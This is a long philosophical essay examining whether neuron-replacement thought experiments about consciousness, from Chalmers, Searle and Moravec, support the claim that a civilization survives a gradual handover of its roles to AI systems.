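# Why neuron-replacement arguments may not carry over to a civilizational handover to AI

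## The neuron-replacement arguments

A neuron-replacement argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces a conscious person's neurons one by one with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, until no neurons remain. The question is whether the person still experiences colours, sounds and pains at the end and, if not, when those experiences disappeared. Proponents conclude that experience survives the whole series. They hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, and that its substrate, the material those parts are made of, matters only indirectly.

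The idea goes back at least to 1980, when the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined circuit chips replacing brain cells one by one. Most later writers discuss the version that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Some writers now reason similarly about a civilizational handover, in which most of the important roles in a society pass from people to AI systems. If each AI does what the person before it did, perhaps the civilization survives as the mind does. How far that comparison holds depends on the many assumptions Chalmers made about the neurons.

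### Functional organization

Chalmers wanted to know which physical properties of a brain give rise to experience. Other people had suggested its biochemistry, or quantum effects. His own candidate was the brain's functional organization, meaning the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts consist of. Anyone who wants to specify one has to list three things:

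- the components;
- the possible states of each component;
- the rules of dependence, which give each component's next state from the earlier states of all the components and the inputs, and give the system's outputs from the component states.

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the states of the n components at one moment and x the input. The rules of dependence are the functions sᵢ(next) = fᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, x), one per component, plus a function g that gives the output from the component states. The specification includes nothing else, such as what the components weigh or whether they are alive.

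A stairwell light with a switch on each floor is about the simplest case. It has two components with two states each, up and down. A push moves one switch, and the lamp is on whenever the two switches are in different positions. Brass switches and transistors can both implement those rules.

Every real system has many functional organizations, because people can divide it into parts and states more or less finely. The grain of a description is how finely it divides the system. A very coarse grain divides a brain into its two hemispheres, and a much finer one divides it into around a hundred billion neurons. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to fix all of a system's behavioural dispositions, meaning everything it would do in any circumstances, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organization at such a grain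 and are in corresponding states at the time. The condition about states excludes cases like a sleeping twin, whose brain might share one's organization without sharing one's experiences.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Organizational invariance is Chalmers's principle that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have the same qualia as the original.

Whether two systems match can depend on the grain at which we describe them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to conscious computers, reproduces an example from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. Three small networks each count eight input pulses and then give an output. The networks are alike if we describe each as a single part with eight states. They differ if we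 describe each as three linked on-off units, because the units connect differently, and the theory assigns the networks different values on its measure of consciousness. So systems that behave identically can still differ at a grain that someone has reason to care about.

It is also unclear who decides what a system's organization is. With enough ingenuity, a person can map the states of a rock onto the steps of almost any computation, a problem that Campero and colleagues trace to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The natural reply is that the rules of dependence must also hold for inputs the system never receives. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) keeps organizational invariance but adds the condition that the organization must belong to the system itself, not to an observer's description of it.

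Chalmers argues only that the laws of nature rule out a silicon copy of a person that has no experience ("absent qualia") or experiences colours reversed ("inverted qualia"). He grants that people can imagine such a copy and that it may be logically possible. Before he wrote, the debate had mostly been a stand-off between intuitions. Ned Block had found it bizarre that the population of China, suitably organized, might have a mind, and John Searle had thought the same of a set of water pipes. Chalmers answers that a mass of neurons seems no more likely to have a mind, yet it does. He intends his thought experiments to break the stand-off by showing what a doubter has to accept, but he says they are not conclusive proof.

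### The fading qualia argument

The argument is a reductio. Chalmers assumes what he wants to refute and follows the consequences.

Suppose absent qualia are possible. Then there could be a functional isomorph of a conscious person, say Chalmers, that has silicon chips instead of neurons and experiences nothing. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot.

A series of cases links the two. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that used to reach the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs, so the neighbouring neurons receive exactly what they would have received before. In the second case, chips replace two adjacent neurons, and a digital link can connect the chips directly. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only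 at its edges, and in the last case none is left. If glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, turn out to matter, chips replace them too. The system stays connected to a body throughout, and every member of the series is a functional isomorph of every other.

Chalmers imagines them all at a basketball game, with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He has rich experiences and Robot, by assumption, has none, so the experience must be lost somewhere between them.

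The person's experience might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then end a whole field of experience, and switching between that neuron and its chip would turn the experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Any particular cut-off would be arbitrary, and if the neuron's own parts were replaced gradually, the experience would come to depend on a few molecules. A sudden disappearance would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any that physicists have found elsewhere.

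Alternatively, experience might fade gradually. A system about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would then have weakened but real experience. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as a mild twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph, so he says and does everything Chalmers does. He exclaims at the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If a brain makes judgments in virtue of its organization, Joe also wrongly judges that his experiences are vivid, and no amount of reflection will correct him.

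Chalmers finds this unbelievable. Joe is conscious and rational, and he reasons exactly as well as Chalmers does. In every familiar case, such beings can judge roughly accurately what they are experiencing. So either experience and judgment are much less closely connected than anyone had reason to think, or the qualia do not fade. If they neither fade nor vanish, they are still present at the end of the series, so Robot is conscious, contrary to the assumption.

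As a person falls asleep, her experience fades gradually and her functioning changes with it. She does not go on believing that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Chalmers accepts this kind of fading, but he finds it incredible that experience could fade while functioning stays fixed.

### No room for a new belief

Searle described the same operation with a worse outcome in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the chips go in, the patient's experience shrinks while her outward behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, outside her control, that she sees a red object. She correctly understands what is happening to her experience but cannot tell anyone.

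Chalmers replies that the system has no room for such knowledge. A belief like "I am going blind", and the horror accompanying it, must correspond to some internal process, even if it never shows in behaviour. But every internal process runs as it did before the operation. The surviving neurons are a subset of the original ones, in the same states, and the full set supported the belief that this was a nice basketball game. Searle would hardly want to say that the new thought resides in the silicon. Unless beliefs are independent of the brain's workings, nobody in the series can come to believe anything that the original person did not.

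The argument depends on Joe's organization staying the same. This keeps his reports and judgments the same too, which is why he cannot notice his loss and why his failure to notice looks so strange. If the chips altered the organization, Joe could form a new belief. He might notice his loss after all, or go blind in the usual way, and Chalmers himself says that his principle does not apply in that case.

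### The dancing qualia argument

If the fading argument works, it shows that a silicon isomorph has experience, but not that it has the same experience as the original. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the systems in between might see intermediate colours, without any of them being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience is. Chalmers addresses this possibility with another thought experiment.

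Suppose that a certain organization produces an experience of red in neurons and blue in silicon. Replacing the neurons a tenth of the brain at a time gives a series of systems between the two. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so some two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, though they differ in no more than a tenth of their make-up. Call these systems Chalmers and Bill. Now suppose that a copy of the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill is installed in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that passes control between it and the neural circuit. When the switch is flipped, Chalmers becomes Bill in every respect that matters, and his experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours dance back and forth. Yet both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same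 way, so he notices nothing, even with his full attention on the apple, and again he cannot form the thought that something odd has just happened.

In 1995 Chalmers thought this even harder to accept than Joe's case. He admitted that the argument cannot exclude colour shifts that are too slight to notice or that occur only at the fringe of attention. He also admitted that the switched circuit has to be fairly small, since switching half a brain might create a new person, and it would be no surprise if that person didn't notice a change.

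Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, think the problem about persons arises even for a small circuit. They treat the body with its original visual cortex and the same body with a silicon cortex as two physical systems that take turns. One has red experiences and the other has blue ones, so experience changes at each switch, but it does not follow that either system experiences the change. To do so, a system would plausibly have to remember what it saw earlier, and they find no argument in Chalmers that it would. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers has since come to regard the fading argument as the stronger of the two.

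### The charge that it is a heap paradox

Philosophers dispute the fading argument even for brains, the case Chalmers designed it for. A common complaint is that it relies on the same reasoning as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Critics see the same reasoning in the claim that replacing all the neurons cannot matter because replacing one cannot.

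Some versions of the argument do have that form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which discusses neuron replacement as a challenge to its own view of consciousness, presents it as an induction. The argument is that replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same, and the replacements continue until the whole brain is silicon. Since every step preserved function, the silicon brain is conscious too.

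Chalmers denies that his argument works like a heap paradox, which gets its force from ignoring the middle of a continuum. He accepts the continuum, allows for the sake of argument that consciousness could dwindle by small steps to nothing, and then examines Joe, a case in the middle. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers never relies on the heap premise that if one system in the series is conscious, so is the next.

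The denial seems right, and it implies that gradualness plays only a small part in Chalmers's version. The small steps count against a sudden disappearance of experience, and the series provides an intermediate case, Joe, to consider. The rest of the argument depends on the claim that a rational being whose organization has not changed cannot be so wrong about its own experience. Someone who borrows only the one-at-a-time replacement is left with the induction, which has the heap problem.

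### Whether to believe Joe

Chalmers describes Joe as free of any functional pathology because Joe has the same functional organization as a healthy person and so functions just as well. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question. The processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, which on a natural reading is a pathology. They count as healthy only if health is defined by functional organization, and anyone who doubts that functional organization settles the facts about experience should not accept that definition.

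The same objection applies to what Chalmers says about blindness denial. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning and confabulate, whereas Joe is sensible in conversation. But Joe would be sensible in conversation whatever he was experiencing. Mogensen thinks the argument's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, though he would not be surprised if someone repaired them, since something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe's case.

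*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel 2024) considers the reader Chalmers has to persuade, who is unsure whether Robot is conscious. This reader does not trust Robot's reports of vivid experiences, since anyone who did would not need the argument. But each system in the series differs from the next by one neuron, and all of them give the same reports, including the fully biological person, whom everybody believes. The reader could therefore start by trusting the person and extend that trust forward to Robot, or start by distrusting Robot and extend that distrust back to the person. Nothing in the set-up favours trust, yet Chalmers needs the reader to trust the reports of the systems in which experience might be fading.

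Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could go wrong. Suppose, as a simplification, that introspection happens in one module of the brain, which gets its information from the visual areas. If chips in the visual areas sent identical signals, the module would return the same verdict whether or not there was any red experience behind them. Similarly, a person looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green would unsurprisingly call the tree green.

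This seems the most damaging of the objections, because it relies on Chalmers's own assumption. If Joe's organization stays the same, he cannot notice a loss, so his failure to notice one is no evidence that nothing was lost. Chalmers suggests that someone might in principle install the backup circuit in him and let him report what happened. He expects to report a constant shade of red and thinks the evidence would then be hard to dispute, but he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed.

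Schwitzgebel rejects this argument but not its conclusion. He argues elsewhere that there are probably aliens that behave in sophisticated ways but have a radically different structure from ours, and that it would be strangely lucky if humans were among the few species with whatever consciousness requires.

### Vagueness and wholes

Mogensen tries to answer the argument without attributing any such error to Joe. His answer assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic, in a sense explained below.

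Suppose an experience is a certain overall pattern of brain activity, just as water is liquid H₂O and not any other clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, since there is presumably no exact amount of neural tissue that a brain must contain. At Joe's stage, then, it is indeterminate whether he has the full vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other, such as a pale pink one. Further along, it becomes determinate that he has none. Mogensen compares this to a bronze of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, one imperceptible speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else.

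Chalmers had called it incredible only that a conscious being could be badly wrong about its experience, and in this story no definitely conscious being is. The story also avoids sudden disappearance, at least if vague statements can lack a truth value. In that case, it is never true that one being in the series has the experience and the next does not.

Some philosophers hold instead that every vague word has a sharp boundary which nobody can know. This commits them to a sudden disappearance of experience, which Mogensen tries to make easier to accept with an analogy. Someone writes out a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The handwriting gets fainter, but the sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow until, at some point, there is no sentence on the page. Experience might likewise keep its content intact until it ends.

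There is also a mathematical defence of sudden disappearance, by Sebastián and Martínez (2024), which Mogensen discusses and rejects. They write H for the vividness of an experience and L for the number of active neurons, and suppose that H changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

While L is large enough, H can remain stable at a positive value. At a threshold, an arbitrarily small drop in L leaves zero as the only stable value, and the experience disappears. Mogensen replies that they offer no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation of this kind, and that H still passes through every intermediate value on its way to zero. Chalmers made much the same point about nonlinear systems in a 1995 footnote.

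Mogensen needs holism because the surgeon need not pick neurons at random. Suppose she replaces all the visual neurons before any others. If visual experience resides in those neurons alone, Joe now has ordinary hearing, an ordinary headache and no sight, and he has failed to notice. That would revive Chalmers's argument in full. To avoid this, Mogensen has to hold that the separate parts of brain activity are conscious only as parts of one overarching pattern, which is present, absent or indeterminate as a whole.

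Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with caveats, so he cannot easily object to it. Others reject it because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But if they are right, experience can occur where introspection may not detect it, so Chalmers's premise about accurate self-judgment is doubtful even without holism. In an earlier version, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) wrote that he had not refuted Chalmers. He felt confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but wavered on whether he could believe the holism.

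Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts even the part about boundaries. *AI and Consciousness* lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might take to be essential to consciousness. One is determinacy, the idea that an experience is always either there or not, which Mogensen must reject. Another is luminosity, the idea that anyone who has an experience is at least in a position to know about it, and Chalmers needs something close to that. Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot learn which of the ten are essential through introspection or by analyzing the concept. If he is right, neither philosophical reflection nor Joe's testimony in a laboratory will settle the fading argument.

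### Whether a chip could do all that a neuron does

These objections all accept Chalmers's assumption that chips could replace neurons. Rosa Cao (2022) doubts it in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. She argues that a brain's metabolism and signalling are inseparable, and that much goes on in it besides all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Nitric oxide carries signals by diffusing through tissue. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Sometimes the unit that matters is smaller than a neuron. A single dendrite, one of the cell's branches, can release transmitter locally with hardly any effect on the cell body. Neurons also keep changing in response to their inputs, so a replacement would have to match a neuron's future dispositions as well as its present output.

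Cao points out that calculating a neuron's chemistry on a chip, instead of reproducing it, would take an enormous amount of computation, even to simulate one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. A replacement that runs too slowly would not do the same job, because speed is part of what a neuron contributes. She is more hopeful about replicating narrow capacities under restricted conditions, where far fewer properties have to match.

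Chalmers anticipated such doubts and answered that if silicon cannot duplicate what a neuron does, then a silicon isomorph of a brain cannot exist, and its absence is no evidence against a principle about isomorphs. Cao agrees and says her view is compatible with organizational invariance. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness, though they disagree among themselves about how good the objections are. They also separate doubts about whether organization is what matters from doubts about whether a computer could have the right organization. Block's recent work raises a doubt of the first kind. According to a summary in the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, he argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness needs the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. If it does, a perfect match of computational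 roles would not be enough.

Cao's challenge is compatible with organizational invariance but narrows the range of systems the principle covers. The more of a neuron's chemistry turns out to affect behaviour, the more finely a replacement has to match the neuron, and the fewer materials it could be made from. Even if organizational invariance is true, a brain might have no functional isomorphs except other brains.

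## How the argument was extended from brains to civilizations

Chalmers only wanted to know whether a perfect silicon copy of a brain would be conscious, so it did not matter to him that the copy could do only what the brain could already do. The engineers and futurists who connected brain replacement with the future of civilization wanted the replacement to have abilities that the brain lacked.

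In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to overtake human intelligence and found it disappointing that people would have to watch without taking part. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, since improved humans would still have neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second. He also thought that transplanting a brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before. So he looked for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

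### Moravec's operation

The patient is awake, beside a computer that could run a human mind but has no program yet. A robot surgeon lays its hand on her exposed brain. Instruments in the hand scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general knowledge of neural architecture to write a program that models this layer, then runs it on the computer. The program receives copies of the tissue's inputs. A screen highlights any difference between its outputs and the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the outputs match almost perfectly.

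The patient then tests the program by pressing a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the layer's signals and send the program's outputs to the surrounding tissue instead. She presses and releases the button repeatedly, and should notice no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer of cells, which no longer affects anything. The hand sinks a little deeper and the process repeats until the skull is empty. Finally the surgeon withdraws its hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient opens her eyes in a new body of her choice.

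The button resembles the switch in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument and is weak evidence about experience for the same reason, which is that the patient would report no difference whether or not her experience had changed. It is a better test of organization, because she might well notice if the program sent the wrong signals to the rest of her brain. But the surgeon compares each program only with the tissue it is about to replace. If the first few programs are slightly off, the tissue below them receives slightly wrong inputs, and the next program can match that tissue perfectly without correcting anything. Errors could build up without any single comparison revealing them.

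Apart from such errors, the operation is a series of like-for-like replacements, in which each new part affects the rest of the system just as the old one did.

### What the patient does next

The new machine has a speed control, which was set to "slow" during the operation to keep the programs synchronized with the remaining brain. The patient now turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. She can copy herself into other machines, keep a backup on tape, or travel between planets as a laser message.

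Other changes follow from the extra speed. She now has time to work out whether to catch a dropped object as it falls, and she would soon be bored, so she edits her program to delay boredom. She then needs more short-term memory for her longer trains of thought, and more long-term memory because a month now feels like a century to her. Her copies live separate lives and later merge their memories, first with one another and then with other people's. In the long run she remembers mostly what happened to others, and Moravec expects life, death and identity to lose their present meaning. He would transfer the minds of dolphins, elephants and whales as well. His story ends in a "supercivilization" that combines all the life of the solar system and turns nonliving matter into mind.

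The surgeon preserves the organization of the patient's mind only until the operation ends. At most, this shows that the person who woke up was the person who lay down. It doesn't show whether she survives later changes, such as acquiring other people's memories and having her mind redesigned. Moravec recognized this, because those changes are the reason for having the operation. A patient who left the speed control at "slow" would still need the robots to explain their discoveries to her in baby-talk.

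A uniform increase in speed might be harmless in itself. Chalmers admits that the dancing argument cannot directly compare systems that run at very different speeds, because a circuit from one would not work properly in the other. But he says one could slow the faster system down and test that, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone altered experience. However, the world around Moravec's patient does not speed up with her, so her interactions with it change immediately, and she soon starts rewriting the program.

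### Successors, children and mergers

Moravec (1994) writes in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He thinks it will probably be possible to preserve a person while replacing every part of her body and brain with a superior substitute, which would not be a like-for-like replacement.

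The same article includes an early account of a civilizational handover. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, companies run without staff, and people live on pensions funded by corporate taxes. People stay safe because they keep the vote and write the law into the companies' software, not through anything like the surgeon's careful matching. Beyond Earth these protections weaken, and former humans and former companies, both of which Moravec calls "Exes", redesign themselves as they please.

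Moravec suggests that general principles might persist. Engineers can "change substance while retaining form", as when radios went from vacuum tubes to transistors but kept the same circuit design, or when bridges went from stone to iron but kept the arch. An Ex might likewise change its detailed design often but rarely alter a "constitution" of general principles. This would preserve far less detail than Chalmers requires, and Moravec expects even the constitutions to evolve as beings with more effective ones multiply.

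In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, stays closer to Chalmers when he discusses brains. He argues that a copy need only reproduce enough of each part's function to preserve that part's important effects on the others. He points out that evolved systems must tolerate most variation in the details of their components, or brains would not work. He adds that people will be machines once they have replaced every part of themselves, so he sees little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". Robots will inherit the earth, he writes, "but they will be our children". Having children is different from surviving, however. People don't usually think that a mother survives as her daughter in the way she survives from one day to the next, and a daughter need not match her mother part for part. Minsky's point about copying brains therefore gives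 little support to his conclusion about heirs.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil prefers to speak of a merger. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he starts from existing devices, such as cochlear implants, brain implants for Parkinson's disease, and circuits that match the processing of clusters of neurons. He predicts that as machines overtake human intelligence, there will "no longer be a clear distinction between human and machine", and that the species will have merged with its technology before the century ends. He asks what difference would remain between a human brain enhanced a millionfold by implants and an AI modelled on a brain and then expanded. In an interview with Big Think, he applies the idea to society as a whole, saying that "we are one human-machine civilization".

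Perhaps little difference would remain between those two minds, but their similarity would not show that either resembles the original human mind. A blurred boundary would not show this either, since day and night differ even though dusk blurs the boundary between them. The merger also involves more than replacement. Publishers Weekly's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his forecast that people will expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. Even if every original neuron stayed in place, it would belong to a larger system with different connections.

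Kurzweil himself doubts that a person would survive gradual replacement. In *Who am I?* (2002), he observes that the body replaces most of its matter within weeks, so only a pattern persists. Yet he argues that if someone scanned him in his sleep and built a perfect copy, the copy would not be him, even if the original were then destroyed. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he concludes that it "means the end of me" even if it preserves the pattern. But ordinary metabolism also replaces him gradually, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved.

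Joho the Blog's *Kurzweil on Self* (2003) gives a counterexample to the step from "the matter changes" to "only the pattern counts". A restaurant constantly brings in new food, and only its menus and recipes stay the same. It hardly follows that someone could make the same recipes from something other than food and still have the same great restaurant. A defender could reply that the replacement was never like-for-like, because non-food would not feed the customers. That seems right, but it means that turnover alone proves very little. Every society replaces nearly all its members within a century and usually carries on. But so far all the replacements have been human beings, who grow up in the society, need food and grow old, so this record is weak evidence about replacements that do none of those things.

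### Ramsahoye's ship

*The Ship of Theseus of the State*, by Max Ramsahoye, is the most direct application of Chalmers's series to a society. The title combines Plato's picture of the state as a ship that needs a wise pilot with the old puzzle about a ship whose owners replace every plank. Ramsahoye quotes Chalmers's description of the first, second and later chips, then asks the reader to think of civilization as a network of intelligent agents in which AI is gradually replacing humans. He notes that states have long survived the death of their members because schooling, class and durable institutions fit each generation into the roles of the last. He thinks AI threatens this continuity.

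He says it is no longer the same ship, because AI agents make it travel so much faster. His conclusion differs from that of Chalmers, who argues that the mind survives replacement. Humans will be unable to steer something that moves faster than they can think, and he regards their loss of control as inevitable. The important question for him is then alignment, meaning whether the new pilots have goals that protect human welfare, morality and culture.

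Ramsahoye describes the AI agents as "functionally interchangeable (and even more efficient)", but being more efficient conflicts with being interchangeable. A chip that fired a thousand times faster than the neuron it replaced would send signals to its neighbours at the wrong times, and Chalmers would not count it as a replacement for that neuron. If the agents were interchangeable with people, the ship would keep its old speed and course. Ramsahoye's series of replacements relies on the agents being interchangeable with people, but his conclusion relies on their being more efficient.

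### The argument in numbered steps

The civilizational argument is rarely stated in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. It follows an argument in Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014) about a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace another 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that has the same functional organization. It is natural to think that Dave after one month is still Dave, that Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one, and so on. If so, Dave is still the same person after the hundredth month, when his brain is entirely silicon.

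In the civilizational version, a role is a position in an institution, together with the information that reaches it, the decisions made in it and the other parts of society it affects. C₀ is a society in which people fill all N important roles, and Cₙ is the same society after AI systems have taken over n of them.

1. What matters about a civilization depends on its functional organization, whoever or whatever fills its roles.
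2. *(The preservation premise.)* Each replacement is like-for-like, so for every n < N, Cₙ₊₁ has the same functional organization as Cₙ.
3. Therefore C_N, in which AI fills every important role, has the same functional organization as C₀.
4. Therefore whatever mattered about C₀ is still present in C_N.

Exact sameness carries over from one step to the next, so step 3 follows from premise 2 without a heap paradox, however many roles there are. But if each replacement only *nearly* preserves the organization, the paradox returns, because differences too small to matter individually may matter together. Suppose that each replacement independently has a 99% chance of preserving the organization. The chance that a hundred replacements all preserve it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a modern society has far more than a hundred important roles. Employers also tend to adopt AI because it does something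 faster or more cheaply than a person, so 99% is a generous estimate.

Premise 1 goes further than Chalmers does. He defends organizational invariance for experience, but says many other properties are not invariant. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, for example, even though a simulated computer is a computer. Personal identity isn't invariant either. A perfect twin would share Chalmers's organization and have the same conscious states, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The unbroken series of small changes persuades Chalmers that Dave survives, especially if Dave's consciousness continues throughout.

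He also warns against relying too heavily on the ship of Theseus. Whether the ship with new planks is the old ship may be a question about words that people could settle by agreeing on a definition, but whether a person survives seems to be a deeper question. A civilization falls awkwardly between the two cases. How people use the name "Norway" may partly settle whether a fully automated Norway would still be Norway, but it would not settle whether the inhabitants lived or died.

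Chalmers comes closest to discussing a society when he imagines replacing neurons with people. Homunculi take over the neurons' jobs one at a time, or ordinary people do so by radio. Each person can then take on more neurons, keeping written records of their states, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks the whole system would still have experiences, however many people ran it, as long as its causal organization survived, even if only among marks on paper. But this population copies a single brain. If it has a mind, that is because it has the causal organization of a person's brain, and Chalmers does not suggest that a country has that organization.

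His principle also doesn't imply that an AI in an accountant's job has the accountant's experiences. The AI might do everything she does for the firm without reproducing the organization of her brain. A handover could therefore fully satisfy premise 2 at the level of roles and leave a society whose institutions worked as before while nobody in them felt anything. Anyone who thinks a civilization matters mainly because of the lives people lead in it has good reason to doubt premise 1.

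### What follows when the organization changes

Searle imagined a patient whom the chips slowly paralyse, as well as the one who secretly goes blind. Chalmers dismisses the paralysis case as irrelevant to his principle. If a silicon system does not duplicate the original organization, he writes, the principle "does not even come into play".

He also accepts that experience can fade when functioning changes, as it does when someone falls asleep. Simpler animals, such as trilobites, presumably have less experience than people, but they can also do less. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than a human's, and its visual system also distinguishes fewer colours.

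Organizational invariance is a conditional. Write O(a) for the functional organization of a system a, including the state it is in, and E(a) for its experiences. The principle then says that

if O(a) = O(b), then E(a) = E(b).

When O(a) and O(b) differ, the principle does not predict whether E(a) and E(b) also differ. For example, learning to read changes the organization of a brain, and the reader remains conscious. A general anaesthetic also changes how a brain functions, but the patient loses consciousness.

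The civilizational argument has the same limit. If AI systems take over a society's roles and change how it makes decisions, premise 2 is false, and the argument gives no reason to expect either that the civilization will survive or that it won't. France, for example, reorganized itself drastically after 1789, yet historians still treat it as one country. A critic who shows that a handover would change how society is organized has defeated one argument for survival, but would need another argument to show that anything valuable would be lost.

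For minds that change their organization, Chalmers relies on psychological continuity, which means keeping memories and having later mental states arise from earlier ones in the right way. If someone's mind is overhauled one component at a time until it has a wholly different cognitive architecture, he thinks it reasonable to say that the person survives, provided there is "reasonable psychological continuity" at each stage. Gradual change matters much more to this argument than to the one about fading qualia. To apply it to a society that reorganizes itself during a handover, someone would have to say what the social counterpart of psychological continuity is and how much of it each stage must preserve. Moravec's patient keeps some of her memories at every merger but ends up remembering mostly other people's lives, so a series of small steps may not be enough.

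## What would count as the same organization in a society

According to the civilizational argument, a society keeps its functional organization whenever an AI takes over a role and does the same job. To check this for a real society, someone would have to list its components, their possible states and how those states depend on one another. A reasonable first attempt for a brain treats neurons as components that either fire or don't, but every item on the list is open to dispute for a country.

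### Persons, roles or institutions

The components of a society might be people. Some metaphysicians hold that a group's members are essential to it, so a journal's editorial board becomes a different group when one editor replaces another. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, contrasts them with structuralists, who think a group survives as long as its structure does. A defender of the civilizational argument should side with the structuralists, because on the other view ordinary turnover would already have ended every society we know of.

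Roles are then the obvious components. Structuralists describe an organized group as a network of positions plus whoever occupies them, so the US Supreme Court stayed the same court when Amy Coney Barrett succeeded Ruth Bader Ginsburg. But Lasagni argues that a structure can also restrict who may occupy a position. The band Florence and the Machine has changed musicians since 2007 and fans still treat it as the same band, though they probably wouldn't if Florence Welch left. Some social roles may have such restrictions. If a juror has to be one of the defendant's peers, an AI can't be a juror, however well it weighs the evidence. A legislature could drop the requirement, but that would be a reorganization because it would change the role.

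People and roles also don't match one to one. An accountant is also a voter, a customer and a daughter, and when an AI takes over her job she remains in the society, with more free time and less money. Even if the AI does the job perfectly, the society now has an extra component, and an old one is in a new state. For the rest of the organization to stay fixed, she would have to spend, vote and talk to her neighbours exactly as she would have done if she had kept her job. This problem does not arise in Chalmers's argument, because a neuron has a single place in the brain and is gone once it is replaced.

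Treating whole institutions as the components doesn't solve this problem. A tax office that sends out the same bills counts as the same component whether people or machines run it, and the description leaves out its former staff.

The boundary of a society is also unclear. As one reasonable way to draw the line, Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, suggests that the United States might include its citizens and residents and their artifacts, especially their computers, but not its terrain or unharvested crops. A handover moves work from some parts of the country to others if computers are already parts of it, but from the country to its environment if they are not.

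### States and inputs

Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, had to make choices like these when they calculated versions of phi, the measure of consciousness from integrated information theory, for real groups. Roughly, phi is high when the state of the whole system at one time explains more about its state at another time than the parts do separately.

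Engel and Malone studied 68 groups of four people doing tasks together. They treated each person as a component with two states, talking or not talking. For the groups that met face to face, they tried several time delays and kept the one at which average phi peaked, about two seconds. For machines on an internet backbone, the state was whether a machine was sending data, and the best time step was 100 milliseconds. Groups with higher phi did better across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.40 for the face-to-face groups and 0.35 for groups that used text chat.

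So a very crude description of a group can capture something useful, though Engel and Malone acknowledge that simpler measures might predict performance just as well. But their description omits what people said. If an AI spoke and stopped speaking at the same times as the person it replaced, the recorded pattern would be unchanged, even if the AI gave the opposite advice.

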